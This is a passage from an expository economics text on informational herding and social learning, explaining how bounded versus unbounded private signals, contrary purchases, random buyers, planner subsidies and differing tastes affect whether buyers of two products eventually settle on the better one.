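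The martingale property lets us calculate the probability of a wrong herd without tracing the purchases. The public belief that A is better starts at 1/2 and ends at either 3/4 or 1/4. Its average final value must be 1/2, so the two outcomes are equally likely. If it ends at 3/4, everyone buys A, which is the worse product with probability 1/4. If it ends at 1/4, everyone buys B, which is also worse with probability 1/4. The worse product therefore prevails with probability 1/4, while a buyer who sees no earlier purchases chooses wrongly with probability 3/8.

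Bounded signals can also produce true cascades, even when they vary continuously. Suppose that each buyer's source is right between 70% and 80% of the time, with every value in that range equally likely. One purchase of A puts the public odds at 3 to 1 in favor of A, and a second raises them to about 4.35 to 1. The strongest possible signal for B gives odds of only 4 to 1, so the third buyer is in a cascade. Ban and Koren found that when the best sources are right 80% of the time, cascades become possible once the worst are right about 62% of the time. They also proved a general condition for a cascade to be possible, which is roughly that a single purchase can move the public odds past the strongest opposing signal. They give a counterexample showing that an earlier condition, by Herrera and Hörner, does not hold in general.

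### How the risk depends on the strongest signal

Suppose that the strongest possible signal for either product gives odds of *K* to 1 and that the market starts from even odds. A herd can last only if the public odds for the leading product end up at *K* or more, since at lower odds purchases would still reveal enough information to keep changing the public odds. Those odds also can't end up above *K*², because the public evidence behind a herd is never stronger than two of the strongest signals combined. The probability that the worse product prevails is therefore between 1/(1 + *K*²) and 1/(1 + *K*).

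With *K* = 3, this gives a range from 10% to 25%. The bounded example is at the top of the range because the public odds in a limit cascade stop at exactly *K*. The herd is therefore only as reliable as a single buyer with the strongest possible signal. If the strongest signals make a buyer 99% sure, the probability of a wrong herd is at most 1%.

The change from bounded to unbounded signals is less abrupt than it sounds from the theorem. In Ban and Koren's model, when a signal's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and some maximum, the public belief in the leading product climbs towards that maximum. After eight purchases of that product in a row, the belief is about 55% if the maximum is 55%, nearly 77% if it is 77%, and 94% and still rising if it is 100%. The probability that the worse product prevails is one minus the maximum, so it falls from 25% to 10% to 1% as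 the maximum rises from 75% to 90% to 99%, and reaches zero only at 100%.

These bounds do not depend on how common strong signals are. If only one buyer in a million can be 99% sure, the probability that the worse product prevails for good is still no more than 1%. But millions of people may buy before one of them receives a signal that strong, and Brandl and colleagues note that even with unbounded signals the expected number of wrong purchases can be infinite.

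### When strong evidence is possible against only one product

Signals may be arbitrarily strong in only one direction, which makes them neither bounded nor unbounded. For example, a trial of A might expose a fault so serious that A is almost certainly the worse product, while a trial that goes well is only mildly reassuring. The private belief that A is better can then come arbitrarily close to 0 but not to 1.

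Suppose, for example, that a buyer's signal *s* lies between 0 and 1, with density 2*s* if A is better and uniform density if B is better. Her private odds for A are then 2*s*, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 but never exceed 2. When the public odds for A are *L*, she buys A if *s* is above 1/(2*L*). Each purchase of A raises the public odds by exactly 1/2, so a run of them takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on without limit. A single purchase of B takes the odds to exactly 1/2, however high they were. The strongest signal for A can only bring odds of 1/2 back to even, so from then on everyone buys B.

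If B is better, the chance that the first *n* buyers all choose A is 1/(*n* + 1). This goes to zero as *n* grows, so eventually someone buys B and the market settles on it. If A is better, the chance that nobody ever buys B is 1/2. In the other half of those markets, some buyer gets a signal bad enough to make her choose B, and A never sells again. This can happen even after a long run of A purchases, though it becomes steadily less likely as the run gets longer.

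Only a wrong herd on B can therefore last, because no strong evidence against B is possible. If buyers wrongly herd on A, someone will eventually find a nearly conclusive reason to avoid it. According to Chen, learning requires that signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against each action, not just against one of them.

The product whose faults are easier to prove can therefore lose even when it is better. Suppose A has a long public service record, in which a buyer might find a damning pattern of failures, and B has no comparable record. Buyers can then abandon A by mistake and never return, because no single buyer can learn anything bad enough about B to justify switching back.

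### Can anyone tell the difference?

Bikhchandani and colleagues object that no evidence can distinguish a market in which extremely informative signals are extremely rare from one in which they don't exist. They conclude that an economist's choice between the two assumptions is largely a matter of convenience, and they cite Gale, who took a similar view in a 1996 review. Gale also pointed out that very slow learning may look exactly like learning that has stopped.

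Even a large sample may not show whether private signals can be arbitrarily strong. If one buyer in a million has a nearly conclusive signal, a record of ten thousand purchases has only about a 1% chance of including such a buyer. A larger record could include one, but it would still not reveal signals that occur once in a billion purchases. Knowing roughly how signals arise does not help much either. Inspection readings can be arbitrarily strong signals if their errors are normal but not if they are Laplace, and the difference depends on how often very large errors occur, which is the hardest thing about a distribution to measure.

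Chamley (2020), in *Notes on Information and Coordination*, simulates what amounts to a market in which A is better, the public belief in A starts at 27%, and each buyer gets a reading with normal errors. Readings average 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better, with a standard deviation of 4. These signals are unbounded, so buyers are certain to settle on A eventually. Yet in 97 of 100 simulated markets, none of the first 500 buyers chose A. The first buyer would need a reading almost four standard deviations above average to choose it, which happens about once in 19,000 times. For a private belief of 99%, she would need a reading about eighteen standard deviations above average, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 10^74. If we removed every signal stronger than that, the signals would become bounded and a wrong herd could last for ever, but no market could ever have enough buyers for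 anyone to notice the difference.

Chamley concludes that cascades describe learning from other people's choices better than the theorem about convergence to the truth does. He considers the literature's focus on whether beliefs eventually converge "seriously misleading," since converging slowly to the truth may be no better for most buyers than converging quickly to a mistake. This seems right for any market with a limited number of buyers, because both products could be discontinued before the better one wins.

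Bounded signals are clearly the more realistic assumption in some markets. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that people often learn about products through casual conversation, such as by asking whether a film is worth seeing and hearing "Yeah." Such a signal has only a few possible values, none of them conclusive, so the researchers expect true cascades in these cases. They add that if buyers have to pay even a little for signals, buyers eventually stop acquiring them, and how strong the signals could have been no longer matters.

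The distinction between bounded and unbounded signals still helps identify what could dislodge a herd. A few buyers with much better information might do so, provided that their information can count against the leading product. Adding more buyers with the same moderately reliable information will not, since a wrong herd can last forever however many of them there are. An economist can apply this without knowing whether signals are literally unbounded. If some buyers can be 99% sure that the leading product is worse, and such buyers arrive often enough to matter within the product's lifetime, a wrong herd on it is unlikely to last.

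## What does a nonconformist purchase reveal, and do such purchases ever stop?

A buyer who is nearly sure that the leading product is worse can end a herd only if later buyers learn something from her purchase. They can't see her signal, but if the crowd favours A and they know she is rational, they can infer from her buying B that her signal was strong enough to outweigh all the earlier purchases. A buyer who chooses the product that the public belief disfavours, for whatever reason, is a *nonconformist*, and her purchase is a *contrary purchase*.

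### The overturning principle

According to the *overturning principle*, one contrary purchase by a rational buyer makes the public belief favour the product she chose, however many people bought the other one before her. *Learning about Informativeness* traces the principle to Peter Sørensen's 1996 doctoral thesis and his later article with Smith. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) prove it in a few lines in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*.

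Suppose she buys B. Given the earlier purchases and her own signal, she must think the probability that A is better is at most 1/2, or she would have bought A. Later buyers don't know exactly what she believed, so the new public belief is the average of all the beliefs that could have led her to buy B, weighted by how likely each one is. Each of those beliefs is at most 1/2, so the new public belief is too. This argument holds however strong signals can be.

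The belief can be exactly 1/2 if buyers are sometimes indifferent, as happens in the binary model when the second buyer tosses a coin and goes against the first. With signals that vary continuously, indifference has probability zero, and the belief strictly favors the nonconformist's choice.

In the unbounded example, where the signal has density 2*s* if A is better and 2 − 2*s* if B is better, ten purchases of A raise the odds that A is better to 21 to 1. Buyer 11 then chooses B only if her private belief in A is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. The chance of this is 1 in 484 if A is better and 43 in 484 if B is better. Her purchase of B therefore raises the odds for B by a factor of 43, from 1/21 to slightly over 2. The tenth purchase of A had raised the odds for A only from 19 to 21, because buyer 10 was very likely to buy A anyway.

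The order of purchases now matters as well as the totals, which were all a buyer needed in the binary model. Ten purchases of A followed by one of B leave the odds at 2 to 1 for B, while one purchase of B followed by ten of A leaves them at about 20 to 1 for A. Someone with no signal should copy the most recent buyer, who saw the same earlier purchases and also had a signal. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* uses this fact to calculate, from the public belief alone, how often buyers are wrong.

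How far the belief turns depends on how rare strong signals are. In the bounded example from the previous section, eight purchases of A take the odds to 2.95 to 1 for A, and a purchase of B then takes them to about 1.01 to 1 for B. When very strong signals are rare, a nonconformist's signal was probably only just strong enough to justify her choice. Suppose the chance of a private belief below *q* shrinks like *q* to the power α as *q* approaches zero. A contrary purchase after a long run then leaves odds of about (1 + 1/α) to 1 for the product just bought. In the unbounded example α is 1, which gives the 2 to 1 above. If α were 10, the odds would be only 1.1 to 1.

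A contrary purchase therefore doesn't necessarily start a herd on the other product. After ten purchases of A and one of B in the unbounded example, the next buyer still has about a 25% chance of choosing A.

### Why contrary purchases end although they remain possible

With unbounded signals, nonconformists are "persistent" only in the sense that a contrary purchase is possible after any history. Even after a million purchases of A, the next buyer may get a signal that makes her choose B. But with probability 1 there is a last contrary purchase, and everyone after it buys the same product. Bikhchandani and colleagues find this somewhat surprising.

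We already know that contrary purchases must end, because a belief that converges to the truth can't keep crossing 1/2. To see why they end only when the crowd is right, we can follow a run of A purchases that starts with the first buyer. When buyer *n* arrives, the odds for A are 2*n* − 1, so she buys B if her private belief in A is below 1/(2*n*). The chance of this is

*1/(4n²) if A is better, and 1/n − 1/(4n²) if B is better.*

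| Buyer *n* | Chance she breaks the run, if A is better | Chance she breaks the run, if B is better | First *n* buyers all choose A, if A is better | First *n* buyers all choose A, if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 44% | 70% | 14% |
| 5 | 1% | 19% | 67% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 65% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.0025% | 1.0% | 64% | 0.3% |

Both chances shrink towards zero, but at different rates. The chances in the second column, summed over all buyers, come to π²/24, or about 0.41. Those in the third column have no finite total, since the sum of 1/*n* grows without limit.

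The run can last for ever if, and only if, the buyers' chances of breaking it add up to a finite total. Once we fix which product is better, buyers' signals are independent, so multiplying the factors 1 − *c*, where *c* is each buyer's chance of breaking the run, gives the probability that it survives. Each factor is at most *e* to the power −*c*, so this probability is at most *e* to the power of minus the total, which is zero if the total is infinite. If the total is finite, the chances beyond some buyer add up to less than 1/2, so the run has some chance of getting that far and then at least an even chance of never breaking.

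If A is better, the infinite product equals 2/π, so a run on A that starts with the first buyer lasts for ever with probability of about 0.64. If B is better, the run reaches *n* buyers with probability of about 1/(π*n*), so doubling *n* halves that probability.

The two rates differ because a buyer who goes against odds of 2*n* − 1 needs a signal at least 2*n* − 1 times as likely when B is better as when A is better. Such signals are therefore much rarer when the crowd is right than when it is wrong, and the gap widens as the run gets longer. In this example, the chance of a contrary purchase is 4*n* − 1 times as high in a wrong run as in a right one.

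The public odds in the table can also be checked against the chance of the run itself. A run of ten purchases of A has a 65% chance if A is better and a 3.1% chance if B is. The ratio of these chances is 21, which is exactly the public odds. The ratio equals the public odds for any kind of signal if each product is equally likely to be the better one at the start.

Arieli and colleagues calculate the rates for other distributions in a study of buyers who misjudge one another's information. If buyers judge it correctly and strong signals become rarer like *q* to the power α, the chance of a contrary purchase shrinks like 1/*n* in a wrong run and like 1/*n* to the power 1 + 1/α in a right one. When α is 10, the second exponent is only 1.1, so the two rates are much closer than in the worked example, although the chances still add up to a finite total in a right run and an infinite total in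 a wrong one.

Runs that start later behave similarly. Suppose A is better but buyers have been choosing B. Eventually someone buys A, which puts the odds for A between 2 and 2.5 to 1. From then on, the probability that nobody ever buys B again is at least π/4, or about 79%. At least one buyer chooses B in about 36% of markets, but at most 8% have a second run on B and fewer than 2% have a third. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* proves that the probability of *n* or more switches falls at least geometrically with *n* for every unbounded signal distribution. A market that takes a long time to settle on the better product is therefore more likely to have had one very long run on the worse one than many short runs.

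### How the strongest possible signal matters

The possibility of a contrary purchase is not enough to guarantee learning. In the bounded example, the chance of one never reaches zero, but it shrinks geometrically from buyer to buyer. The chances therefore have a finite total even in a wrong run, which is why such a run can last for ever. If B is better, the total is about 1.46, and a run on A starts with the first buyer and lasts for ever about 15% of the time. If A is better, the total is about 0.71, and this happens about 44% of the time. The second probability is three times the first, matching the limit on the public odds.

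A contrary purchase is at most three times as likely in a wrong run as in a right one, because no signal can give odds stronger than 3 to 1. The probability of a contrary purchase therefore falls at the same geometric rate in both kinds of run in the long run. With unbounded signals, the probability in a wrong run keeps growing relative to the probability in a right one.

Ban and Koren calculated how the chance of a contrary purchase depends on the strongest possible signal. They assumed that a source's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and some maximum, and that everyone so far has bought the same product. Their figures give equal weight to the case where that product is better and the case where it is worse:

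| Most reliable possible source | After 1 purchase | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 66% | 25% | 13% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 77% | 25% | 14% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 25% | 17% | 10% | 5.6% |

Weighting the two cases equally overstates how often an observer should expect a contrary purchase, because after eight identical purchases the leading product is probably better. Weighting them by the public belief instead reduces the 5.6% in the last row to 0.9%.

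After one or two purchases of the same product, the strength of the strongest possible signal has little effect on the chance of a contrary purchase. After eight, a contrary purchase is about 26 times as likely if that maximum is 100% as if it is 55%. An economist estimating the maximum from sales records would therefore need long runs of purchases of the same product, and would learn little from markets where the lead kept changing early on.

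For any maximum *q* below 100%, each further purchase eventually multiplies the chance of a contrary purchase by a constant factor of *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This factor is about 0.5 when the maximum is 55%, 0.65 when it is 77% and 0.98 when it is 99%. A market where the best sources are right 99% of the time therefore keeps producing contrary purchases for much longer, even though its signals are still bounded. The factor reaches 1 only at 100%, where the decline is slower than any geometric one.

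### If some buyers choose at random

A buyer who goes against the crowd may have a strong signal, which is the only explanation considered so far, but may also have made a mistake or want something different from a vacuum cleaner than other people do. Smith and Sørensen allow for both of these other possibilities. They represent mistakes by adding "crazy" types: a fixed share of buyers always choose A, and another fixed share always choose B, whatever they see. Everyone knows how common these buyers are, but nobody can recognise them.

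Suppose that 5% of buyers always choose A, 5% always choose B, and the rest are rational and have signals from the unbounded example. To a later buyer, this looks the same as 10% of buyers tossing a coin. When the public odds are 21 to 1 for A, about nine in ten purchases of B come from buyers who always choose B. A purchase of B therefore lowers the odds only to about 8.4 to 1 for A. A second in a row lowers them to 2.2 to 1, and a third shifts them to 1.7 to 1 for B.

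The overturning principle fails when some buyers choose at random, because its proof assumes that a nonconformist has a good reason. At odds of 21 to 1 against B, a single purchase of B no longer makes the crowd switch if more than about one buyer in 220 chooses at random. The longer the odds against B, the more readily later buyers attribute a purchase of B to chance. If 10% of buyers choose at random and the odds are 201 to 1, a purchase of B lowers them only to about 171 to 1.

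Learning still succeeds when signals are unbounded. At any public belief short of certainty, some rational buyers would go against the crowd, and they are more likely to do so if the crowd is wrong. Random buyers shrink this difference but don't remove it, so every purchase still moves the public belief. By the same reasoning as in the previous section, the belief can settle only on the truth.

Random buyers go on making contrary purchases forever, so a herd in the strict sense never forms. In this example, rational buyers never stop making them either. Once A has a long lead, each purchase of A adds about 1.9 to the odds that A is better, and each purchase of B subtracts about 36. B purchases are rare enough that these changes nearly cancel out, and the odds grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of purchases. The chance that a rational buyer wrongly chooses B then shrinks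 like 1/*n* instead of 1/*n*², and the sum of these chances over all buyers is infinite. These mistakes are still very rare, at roughly one per ten markets between the thousandth buyer and the millionth, and the share of rational buyers who choose the worse product falls to zero.

A market with bounded signals can still end up favouring the worse product when some purchases are random. Smith and Sørensen show that randomness does not change the public beliefs at which rational buyers stop using their signals. In the bounded example, the odds still end up at 3 to 1 for one product or the other, and the favoured product is the worse one a quarter of the time. As the odds approach 3 to 1, a contrary purchase hardly moves them, because later buyers attribute it almost entirely to chance.

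### If the signals are worthless

Contrary purchases can also continue forever when every buyer is rational but nobody's signal contains any information. This can happen in *Learning about Informativeness*, where buyers don't know whether the source of their signals is informative. The two products look equally good at the start, so a buyer would have no reason to prefer either one if her signal were worthless, and she loses nothing by treating it as informative.

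Whether sales ever settle then depends, as before, on whether the probabilities of breaking a run have a finite sum. Suppose the worthless source produces private beliefs that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while buyers interpret them as in the unbounded example. Buyer *n* breaks a run with probability 1/(2*n*), whichever product is leading. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so every run eventually breaks and buyers switch between A and B for ever. If the beliefs instead cluster around 1/2, with density 6*s*(1 − *s*), the probability is about 3/(4*n*²). The sum is then finite, so buyers may all settle on one product for no good reason.

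*Learning about Informativeness* calls endless switching "perpetual disagreement" and shows that it is exactly what an outside observer needs to identify a worthless source, because buyers with an informative source would eventually stop switching. If buyers can reach a consensus even when their signals are worthless, an observer who sees a consensus can never be certain that it rests on any information.

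The paper also simulated 1,000 markets for each of two worthless sources, both of which produced normally distributed signals. The first source's signals varied more than an informative source's would, and the second's varied less. With the first source, the observer's average belief that the source was informative had fallen to about 30% after 60 buyers, and switches were still accumulating. With the second, it levelled off at around 48% after 20 buyers, and the switching soon stopped.

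These results hold only if neither product is favoured at the start. If one is even slightly favoured, buyers who become sufficiently convinced that their signals are worthless will ignore them and buy that product. Their purchases then reveal nothing more about the products or the source, so the observer may never learn whether the signals were any good.

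## How long can the worse product lead before buyers abandon it?

With unbounded signals, a run of purchases of the worse product always ends, but its expected length can be infinite. In the unbounded example, a wrong run on A that starts with the first buyer reaches *n* buyers with probability of about 1/(π*n*). The expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all *n*, which grows without limit.

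Most wrong runs are short, but a few enormous ones make the average infinite. If B is better, the first buyer chooses it in three markets out of four, and those markets have no wrong run. Counting them as zero, the wrong run includes an average of 2.3 of the first thousand buyers and 4.5 of the first million. Each tenfold increase in the number of buyers adds only about 0.7 buyers to that average.

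With asymptotic learning, every market has a finite number of wrong purchases, but the average across markets can still be infinite. Economists therefore distinguish it from *efficient learning*, which requires the expected total number of wrong purchases to be finite. Arieli and colleagues credit Sørensen's 1996 thesis with an example of asymptotic learning in which the average is infinite.

### How common strong signals must be

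The exact condition for efficient learning comes from Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that a buyer's private belief is below *q*, before anyone knows which product is better, and suppose that signals for A and for B are equally strong. Learning is efficient if and only if

*the integral of 1/F(q) from 0 to 1 is finite.*

To see where 1/*F* comes from, let the doubt, *d*, be the public probability that the leading product is the worse one. If the run is wrong, the next buyer breaks it with probability of about 2*F*(*d*), so each purchase that continues it reduces the doubt by about that fraction. Lowering the doubt by a small amount Δ therefore takes about Δ/(2*dF*(*d*)) purchases. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the run is wrong and has lasted this long is roughly proportional to *d* once the run is long. Multiplying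 the number of purchases by this chance cancels the *d*, so this stretch adds an amount roughly proportional to Δ/*F*(*d*) to the expected number of wrong purchases. Adding up all the stretches gives the integral.

Only very small values of *q* can make the integral infinite. If *F*(*q*) behaves like *q* to the power α near zero, learning is efficient when α is below 1 and inefficient when α is 1 or more. A larger α means a thinner tail, so strong signals are rarer. The unbounded example has uniformly distributed private beliefs, so *F*(*q*) = *q* and α is 1, the smallest value at which learning is inefficient.

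Surprisingly, Rosenberg and Vieille found that learning is efficient under the same condition if each buyer sees only the most recent purchase. This version is also easier to calculate. Suppose that buyers' private beliefs are uniform and that the previous buyer was wrong with probability *x*. The next buyer goes against her if her own private belief in that product is below *x*. This has probability 2*x* − *x*² if the previous buyer was wrong and *x*² if she was right. The next buyer is therefore wrong with probability

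*x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).*

Starting from 25% for the first buyer, this gives 18.8%, 15.2%, 12.9% and so on, eventually falling like 1/*n*. The *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* (2019) has a general version of this formula, which gives the following results when private beliefs have density proportional to (*q*(1 − *q*)) to the power α − 1:

| α | Chance of a private belief below 1% | First buyer wrong | Expected wrong purchases in first 1,000 | In first million |
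|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.4% | 18% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 5.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 31% | 30 | 1,000 |

Learning is inefficient in both of the last two rows, but twelve wrong purchases in a million are too few to matter much. When α is close to 1, whether the total is finite has little bearing on a market of realistic size. It matters more as α increases, because the expected number of wrong purchases among the first *n* buyers grows like *n*^(1 − 1/α).

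Seeing only the latest purchase changes how the mistakes are distributed. In the uniform case, the chance that an initial run of wrong purchases reaches *n* buyers falls roughly like 1/*n*², so the run's expected length is finite. But buyers who see only one purchase also abandon the better product more often, and the expected total number of mistakes is still infinite.

Buyers make many more mistakes if each sees one earlier purchase picked at random. Rosenberg and Vieille prove that learning is then inefficient even for values of α below 1, because later buyers may still copy an early mistake. In the uniform case, their formulas imply that about 57,000 of the first million purchases are wrong, compared with 12 when each buyer sees the latest purchase. A shopper who notices a vacuum cleaner in a neighbour's house, without knowing when the neighbour bought it, is closer to the random case.

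### When inspection errors are normal

When inspection readings have normally distributed errors and only the average reading depends on which product is better, strong signals are rarer than under any value of α, so learning is inefficient no matter how accurate the inspections are.

Rosenberg and Vieille also work out a case in which the readings have the same average whichever product is better, but vary more if B is better. An extreme reading is strong evidence for B, but no reading is strong evidence for A. When B is better, the expected length of a wrong run on A is finite only if the variance of the readings is more than twice what it would be if A were better.

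*The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* measures how fast buyers learn by tracking the logarithm of the public odds. If buyers could see earlier signals, the log-odds for the better product would grow in proportion to the number of buyers. When buyers see only purchases, the log-odds always grow more slowly. Each further purchase of the leading product raises its log-odds by roughly the probability that the buyer would have chosen differently if that product were worse, and this probability shrinks as the odds grow.

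In the uniform example, the log-odds grow like log *n*. With normal errors, they grow only like the square root of log *n*. More precisely, if readings average 1 when A is better and −1 when B is better, with standard deviation σ, the log-odds for the better product approach

*(2√2/σ) × √(log n).*

With σ = 2, a buyer who relies only on her own reading is right 69% of the time. A thousand purchases of A in a row raise the odds for A to only about 50 to 1, and a million raise them to about 260 to 1. If buyers could see earlier buyers' readings, eight readings would on average be as informative as the thousand purchases, and eleven as informative as the million.

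A wrong run can therefore last much longer than in the uniform example. If B is better, the chance that the first million buyers all choose A is about 1 in 500 with these normal errors, compared with 1 in 3 million in the uniform example. On average, the initial run alone includes roughly 2,000 wrong purchases among the first million.

The paper also shows that with normally distributed errors, the expected time until buyers make their last mistake is infinite. Even a market that chooses correctly from the start can go wrong late, because the chance that the first mistake comes at buyer *t* falls hardly faster than 1/*t*. Sørensen had conjectured that the expected time to the last mistake was infinite for all signals. The paper refutes this with signals so thick-tailed that the chance of log-odds beyond *x* falls only like a power of *x*. If it falls like 1/*x*, for example, evidence stronger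 than 22,000 to 1 is half as common as evidence stronger than 150 to 1. Few products are likely to produce such signals, though some faults may be unmistakable once a trial reveals them.

### How far buyers should lean against the crowd

Wrong runs last so long partly because buyers ignore the value of their purchases to later buyers. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) work out how buyers would act if they maximised the total benefit to all buyers, giving later buyers somewhat less weight than earlier ones. They find that buyers should always lean against the more popular product if signals meet a technical condition called log-concavity.

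The uniform example shows why. After nine purchases of A, the odds for A are 19 to 1, and buyer 10 chooses B only if her private belief in A is below 5%. Suppose a planner told her to choose B whenever it was below 20%, and everyone knew this:

| | Buyer 10 decides for herself | Buyer 10 leans against the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Her chance of a mistake | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Odds for A if she buys A | 21 | 28.5 |
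| Odds for A if she buys B | 0.49 | 2.1 |

When a buyer leans against the crowd, her purchase of A is much stronger evidence, because she was more willing to choose B. Her purchase of B is weaker evidence and no longer makes the public belief favour B. The overturning principle therefore doesn't apply to buyers who give up some of their own accuracy to help others.

With bounded signals, a herd should still be allowed to form eventually. Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time, each buyer counts 99% as much as the one before, and the public belief that A is better has reached 99.9%. A buyer who always followed her own signal would raise her chance of a mistake from 0.1% to 30%. Each later buyer could gain at most 0.1 percentage points as a result. After weighting, those gains would total at most 9.9 points, less than the 29.9 points she would lose. Smith and colleagues show that herds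 should form less readily as later buyers receive more weight, but that they should still form.

This is similar to one person deciding when to stop experimenting. In *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, Smith and Sørensen (2005) had already argued that herding is a special case of that problem, and that bad herds correspond to an experimenter's failure to learn everything. An experimenter who values the present more than the future may sensibly stop before she is certain.

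Buyers have no reason to make this sacrifice unless someone rewards them. The best scheme that Smith and colleagues found is to reward a buyer if the next buyer copies her. The next buyer also has a private signal, so his choice is some evidence of which product is better. The reward therefore encourages contrary purchases mainly from buyers who have good reason to make them.

A simpler approach is to give buyers a bonus for choosing the less popular product. In *Contrarian Motives in Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2025), the bonus comes from buyers' own taste for being different. It equals *k* times the share of earlier buyers who chose the other product. If everyone so far has chosen A, a buyer will choose A only if they think the probability that A is better is at least (1 + *k*)/2.

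Even a tiny bonus helps in the binary model, because an indifferent buyer then follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. If signals are right 70% of the time, this raises the chance of a correct cascade from 75% to 84%. But a large bonus also leads buyers away from the popular product when the crowd is right.

### Why hiding purchases is not enough

Brandl and colleagues consider a planner who sees every purchase but can't dictate what buyers choose. He decides what to tell each buyer about the purchases, and he can offer her a payment for choosing a particular product. Suppose the better product is worth $100 more to a buyer than the worse one. If α is at least 1, learning can be efficient only if the planner keeps making offers that come arbitrarily close to $100, whatever he discloses. He therefore needs an infinite budget, counting the offers buyers reject as well as those they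 accept.

The proof depends on two limits. The first is on how much a buyer's own signal can help her. In the uniform example, a buyer whose information about earlier purchases points to the wrong product has at least a one-in-four chance of getting a signal that also points to it. Her signal can therefore reduce her chance of a mistake by at most three quarters. To keep mistakes rare, the planner must give buyers accurate information about earlier purchases.

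Second, the planner can learn only a limited amount from buyers who have such accurate information. If a buyer, before seeing her own signal, thinks there is a small probability *d* that the favoured product is worse, her purchase of it raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to *d* to the power α. When α is at least 1, this increase is at most proportional to *d*, which is also the chance that she would make a mistake if she had no signal. Contrary purchases move the log-odds much more, but they are too rare to change this conclusion.

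If the expected number of mistakes were finite, the expected total movement in the log-odds would therefore be finite too. The planner could then never become nearly certain which product was better, and buyers would keep making mistakes at a steady rate, which contradicts the assumption. When α is below 1, the argument fails because purchases can reveal more.

Giving buyers less information may still reduce the number of mistakes. In one example, most signals are right two times in three, but a very small share are conclusive. If everyone sees all the earlier purchases, they follow buyer 1 until someone gets a conclusive signal for the other product, and the initial herd is wrong about 33% of the time. If the planner hides buyer 1's purchase from buyer 2, later buyers see two independent purchases, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to about 26%.

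If a planner offers buyers a small payment for choosing the unpopular product, continued purchases of the popular one become more informative, as in the example with buyer 10. But those purchases also strengthen the public belief in the popular product, so the planner must offer later buyers more to keep them responsive to their signals. A planner who could dictate buyers' choices wouldn't have this problem and could make learning efficient. Learning can also be efficient when buyers slightly underestimate one another's information.

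### Subsidies that few buyers collect

Brandl and colleagues prove that a planner with an infinite budget who shows buyers every earlier purchase can make learning efficient while keeping his expected total spending as low as he likes. He subsidises the unpopular product only when the public belief is extreme. Hardly anyone accepts the subsidy, because a buyer still needs a strong private signal against the popular product to switch. But when a buyer chooses the popular product despite the subsidy, later buyers learn more from her choice than they would have without the offer.

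In the uniform example, the planner could ensure that buyer *t* chooses the unpopular product whenever her private belief in the popular one is below *c* = η/*t*^(2/3), where η is a small number he picks in advance. He offers a subsidy only if she would otherwise need an even lower private belief to choose the unpopular product. The chance that he has to pay buyer *t* is at most 3*c*², and the sum of these chances over all buyers is finite. Each purchase of the popular product adds an amount proportional to *c* to the log-odds, so the log-odds grow at least like the cube root of *t*, much faster than the log *t* of a market without subsidies.

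With η = 0.01, the planner's expected total payments are at most about 11 cents, even with infinitely many buyers. But if everyone chooses A from the start, he makes his first offer only after about 125,000 purchases. With η = 0.1, he starts after about 125 purchases in the same case, and the limit on his expected payments rises to about $11. A planner who wants to help early buyers therefore has to accept a higher expected cost.

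He must also be able to honour very large offers. Once the doubt about the popular product is a tenth of *c*, he has to offer about $82 to persuade a buyer whose private belief in the popular product is just below *c* to choose the other product. The offer approaches $100 as the doubt shrinks further relative to *c*. Buyers must believe that he would pay this to each of them, though almost none will collect.

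## Are strong signals enough when tastes differ or there are more than two possibilities?

The results so far assume that one of the two products is better for everyone. Suppose instead that one vacuum cleaner is more powerful and the other is quieter, but nobody knows which is which. Half the buyers want power and half want quiet, and a purchase doesn't reveal which kind of buyer made it. Signals are as strong as in the unbounded example, but they now indicate which machine is more powerful. The public odds are now the odds that A is the more powerful machine.

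At even odds, if A is more powerful, 75% of power-seekers and 25% of quiet-seekers buy it, which gives A half the market. If B is more powerful, the percentages swap and A still gets half. A's share is also half at any other odds, because the two groups use the same cutoff and buy on opposite sides of it. Later buyers therefore learn nothing from earlier purchases, even though signals are unbounded. Each buyer has to rely on her own signal, and a quarter of buyers get the wrong machine, however many people have bought before them. If later buyers could see what the first buyer wanted, her purchase alone would move the odds to 3 to 1.

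A small change in tastes breaks this exact balance. If 51% of buyers want power, A's share at even odds is 50.5% when it is the more powerful machine and 49.5% when it isn't. Each purchase then shifts the odds by only about 2%, but A's share differs between the two cases at every belief short of certainty, so buyers eventually learn which machine is more powerful.

### Confounded learning

Smith and Sørensen found that buyers can get stuck in a similar way without being evenly divided. In *confounded learning*, buyers with different tastes keep choosing different products, but later buyers can no longer learn from those choices which product is better for whom. Their example is a highway under construction, where drivers bound for Houston need one lane and drivers bound for Dallas need the other. A driver who doesn't know which lane is which can see which lane other cars take, but not which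 city they are headed to.

To see how this works, suppose that B comes with a longer guarantee, which every buyer values at a third of what it is worth to get the right kind of machine. Buyers of both kinds now choose A only if they are at least two-thirds sure that it is the machine they want. If half of them want power, then at even odds they choose as follows:

| | Power-seekers who buy A | Quiet-seekers who buy A | A's share |
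|---|---|---|---|
| A is more powerful | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| B is more powerful | 11% | 56% | 33% |

At other odds, purchases are informative. If buyers think A is probably the more powerful machine, A's sales come mainly from power-seekers and confirm that belief. If they think A is probably the quieter one, A's sales come mainly from quiet-seekers.

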